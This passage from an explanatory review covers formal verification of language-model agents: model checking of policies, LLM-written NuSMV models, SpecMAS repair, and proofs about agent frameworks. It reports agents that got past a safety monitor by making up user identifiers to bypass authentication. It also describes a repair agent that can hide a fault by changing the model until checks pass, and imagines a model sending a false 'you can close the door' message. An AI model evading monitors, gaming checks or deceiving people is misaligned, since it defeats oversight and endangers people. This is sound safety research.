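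1. It describes the current state in a prompt and asks for an action.
2. It reads the action from the answer, and uses a default action or reports an error if it can't find a valid one.
3. It adds the states that can follow this action and repeats the procedure for each new one.

Fixing the policy leaves a model in which only chance determines what happens next. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the exact probability of a failure. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses this construction.

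Gross and colleagues tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer, the largest with about 7 billion weights. They compared these models with policies trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

| Failure | Probability with the language models | With the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| a taxi runs out of fuel | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 0 |
| an agent on a frozen lake falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
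| a stock trader goes bankrupt | 0.15 for one model, 0 for three, one check unfinished after five hours | 0 |

The model that never fell into the water could reach only four states. The shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so the model never reaches the goal either. Its safety, like that of robots that never move, comes from failing to do the task.

Current language models are far stronger than these, so the failure rates are weak evidence of what a model would do today. The method's running time is likely to matter for longer, because the method needs an answer from the model for every reachable state. The largest completed check covered 691 states and took 11 minutes. Checking a small model that reasons at length before answering took over four hours for 17 states on the frozen lake.

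The result also holds only for one combination of model, prompt, answer reader and random seed. With another seed, the same model may choose differently. Each query describes only the current state, whereas most deployed agents remember their earlier conversation. Verifying such an agent would require including the whole conversation in the state, and the number of states would soon be unmanageable.

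Each of these tasks has a single agent and no users or tools. Slippery ice and changing prices represent the environment and follow fixed probabilities, so nobody acts against the agent. To check two robots this way, in every state the program could query the model for each robot and combine the answers into a joint action.

### A model that writes what the checker examines

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, a workshop paper by Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to translate a plan in ordinary English, along with a description of the situation and the goal, into a formal model for the model checker NuSMV. Facts become yes-or-no variables, and actions get preconditions and effects. A variable called "stage" makes the actions happen one after another. NuSMV then checks whether the plan eventually reaches its goal, written F goal.

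They compared this with simply asking the language model whether the plan was valid.

| Method | Correct verdicts, leaving out undecided cases | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 writes a model and NuSMV checks it | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 judges the plan directly | 99.6% | none |
| GPT-4o writes a model and NuSMV checks it | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o judges the plan directly | 80.4% | none |

Both language models did better without the checker. GPT-5 and NuSMV together were right about 89% of the time, counting undecided cases as failures, and took three times as long as GPT-5 alone.

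Ramani and colleagues rightly argue that direct judgements come with no formal guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies only to the formal model, and they found that some of the models GPT-5 generated passed the check without fully matching the plan. An engineer who can't tell which models these are can't be sure that a passed check proves the plan valid.

Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the main bottleneck in the field. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions into a planning language. Its output was grammatically correct in 96.1% of cases but matched the intended problem in only 24.8%. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-5 did here, but a checker can't detect the remaining errors by itself.

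*SpecMAS* uses several AI agents to turn a written operating procedure into a NuSMV model. If a property fails, a debugging agent studies the counterexample and changes the model until every property holds. This helps if the translation was wrong, but if the procedure itself is faulty, the repair hides the fault by removing it only from the model. The designer therefore needs to see the original counterexample.

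In Ramani and colleagues' method, only the plan's actions change anything, and they happen one at a time. In the doorway example, the plan "set the latch, then cross" would pass the check unless the language model included the person. Passing would then show at most that the plan works if nobody interferes, which makes it a weak plan.

Dantas and colleagues mention a 2026 preprint that checks a language model's task assignments for several robots against rules about collisions and the order of tasks. They also report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that checking agents separately misses failures that arise from their interaction.

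| | Moon and Varshney | Gross and colleagues | Ramani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker examines | the framework around a language model | one language model's choices in a small task | a formal model written by a language model |
| What the language model may do | anything the action types allow | only what it answered when queried | nothing, once it has written the formal model |
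| Users and tools | covered by the free choice of action | absent | absent unless the language model adds them |
| Other agents | absent | absent | absent unless the language model adds them |
| Simultaneous actions | no | no | no |

### What a model writes and what it can do

A proof like Moon and Varshney's does not establish whether the agent's statements are true. If the framework permits messages to customers, the agent can obey every rule while giving a customer false advice about a medicine. In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) argue that the conversation itself needs verification, because language models produce made-up facts and contradictions, and people rely on their output.

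One proposal uses a separate agent that questions the language model, or listens to its conversation with a person, and translates its assertions into logic. A prover then checks for contradictions among these assertions, the rules of the dialogue and the requirements. For example, if the model asserts that p implies q and later that q implies r, the two assertions together violate a requirement that r must not follow from p.

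This is a position paper without experiments, and the proposal has some of the same weaknesses as the methods above. Free text has to be translated correctly into logic. The basic check covers the conversation that took place, not every way it might continue. A model can also be consistent and still be wrong. *BEAVER* instead computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has a certain property, but it needs access to the model's weights.

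Moon and Varshney accept that their proof does not cover truthfulness. They reply that many of the worst failures require an action, such as sending confidential data to an outside server, making a payment or deleting a database. If the framework can't carry out that action, the model can't cause the failure, whatever it writes and however clever it is. This argument seems right to me for harms that need a particular action, and blocking the action gives a stronger guarantee than any test of the model can.

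The proof rules out a great deal if the framework offers only a short list of narrow actions, but almost nothing if one of the actions is "run this command", because whatever the model writes can then become an action.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't make an agent useful. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. A monitor stopped up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The agents found other unsafe routes, for instance by making up user identifiers to get past an authentication check. That monitor had not been proved correct. A monitor proved to enforce its rule would block every violation of that rule, but the agent could still try anything the rule doesn't cover.

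The text a model writes can also undermine a proof about actions. Suppose a language model controls r1 and can send messages to the person at the door. With the latch in place and the framework enforcing the earlier policy, r1 is safe whatever the person does, so no message can lead to a jam. Without the latch, the designer might assume that nobody closes the door on a moving robot. The model could make that assumption false by sending "I'm through, you can close the door now" while r1 is still crossing.
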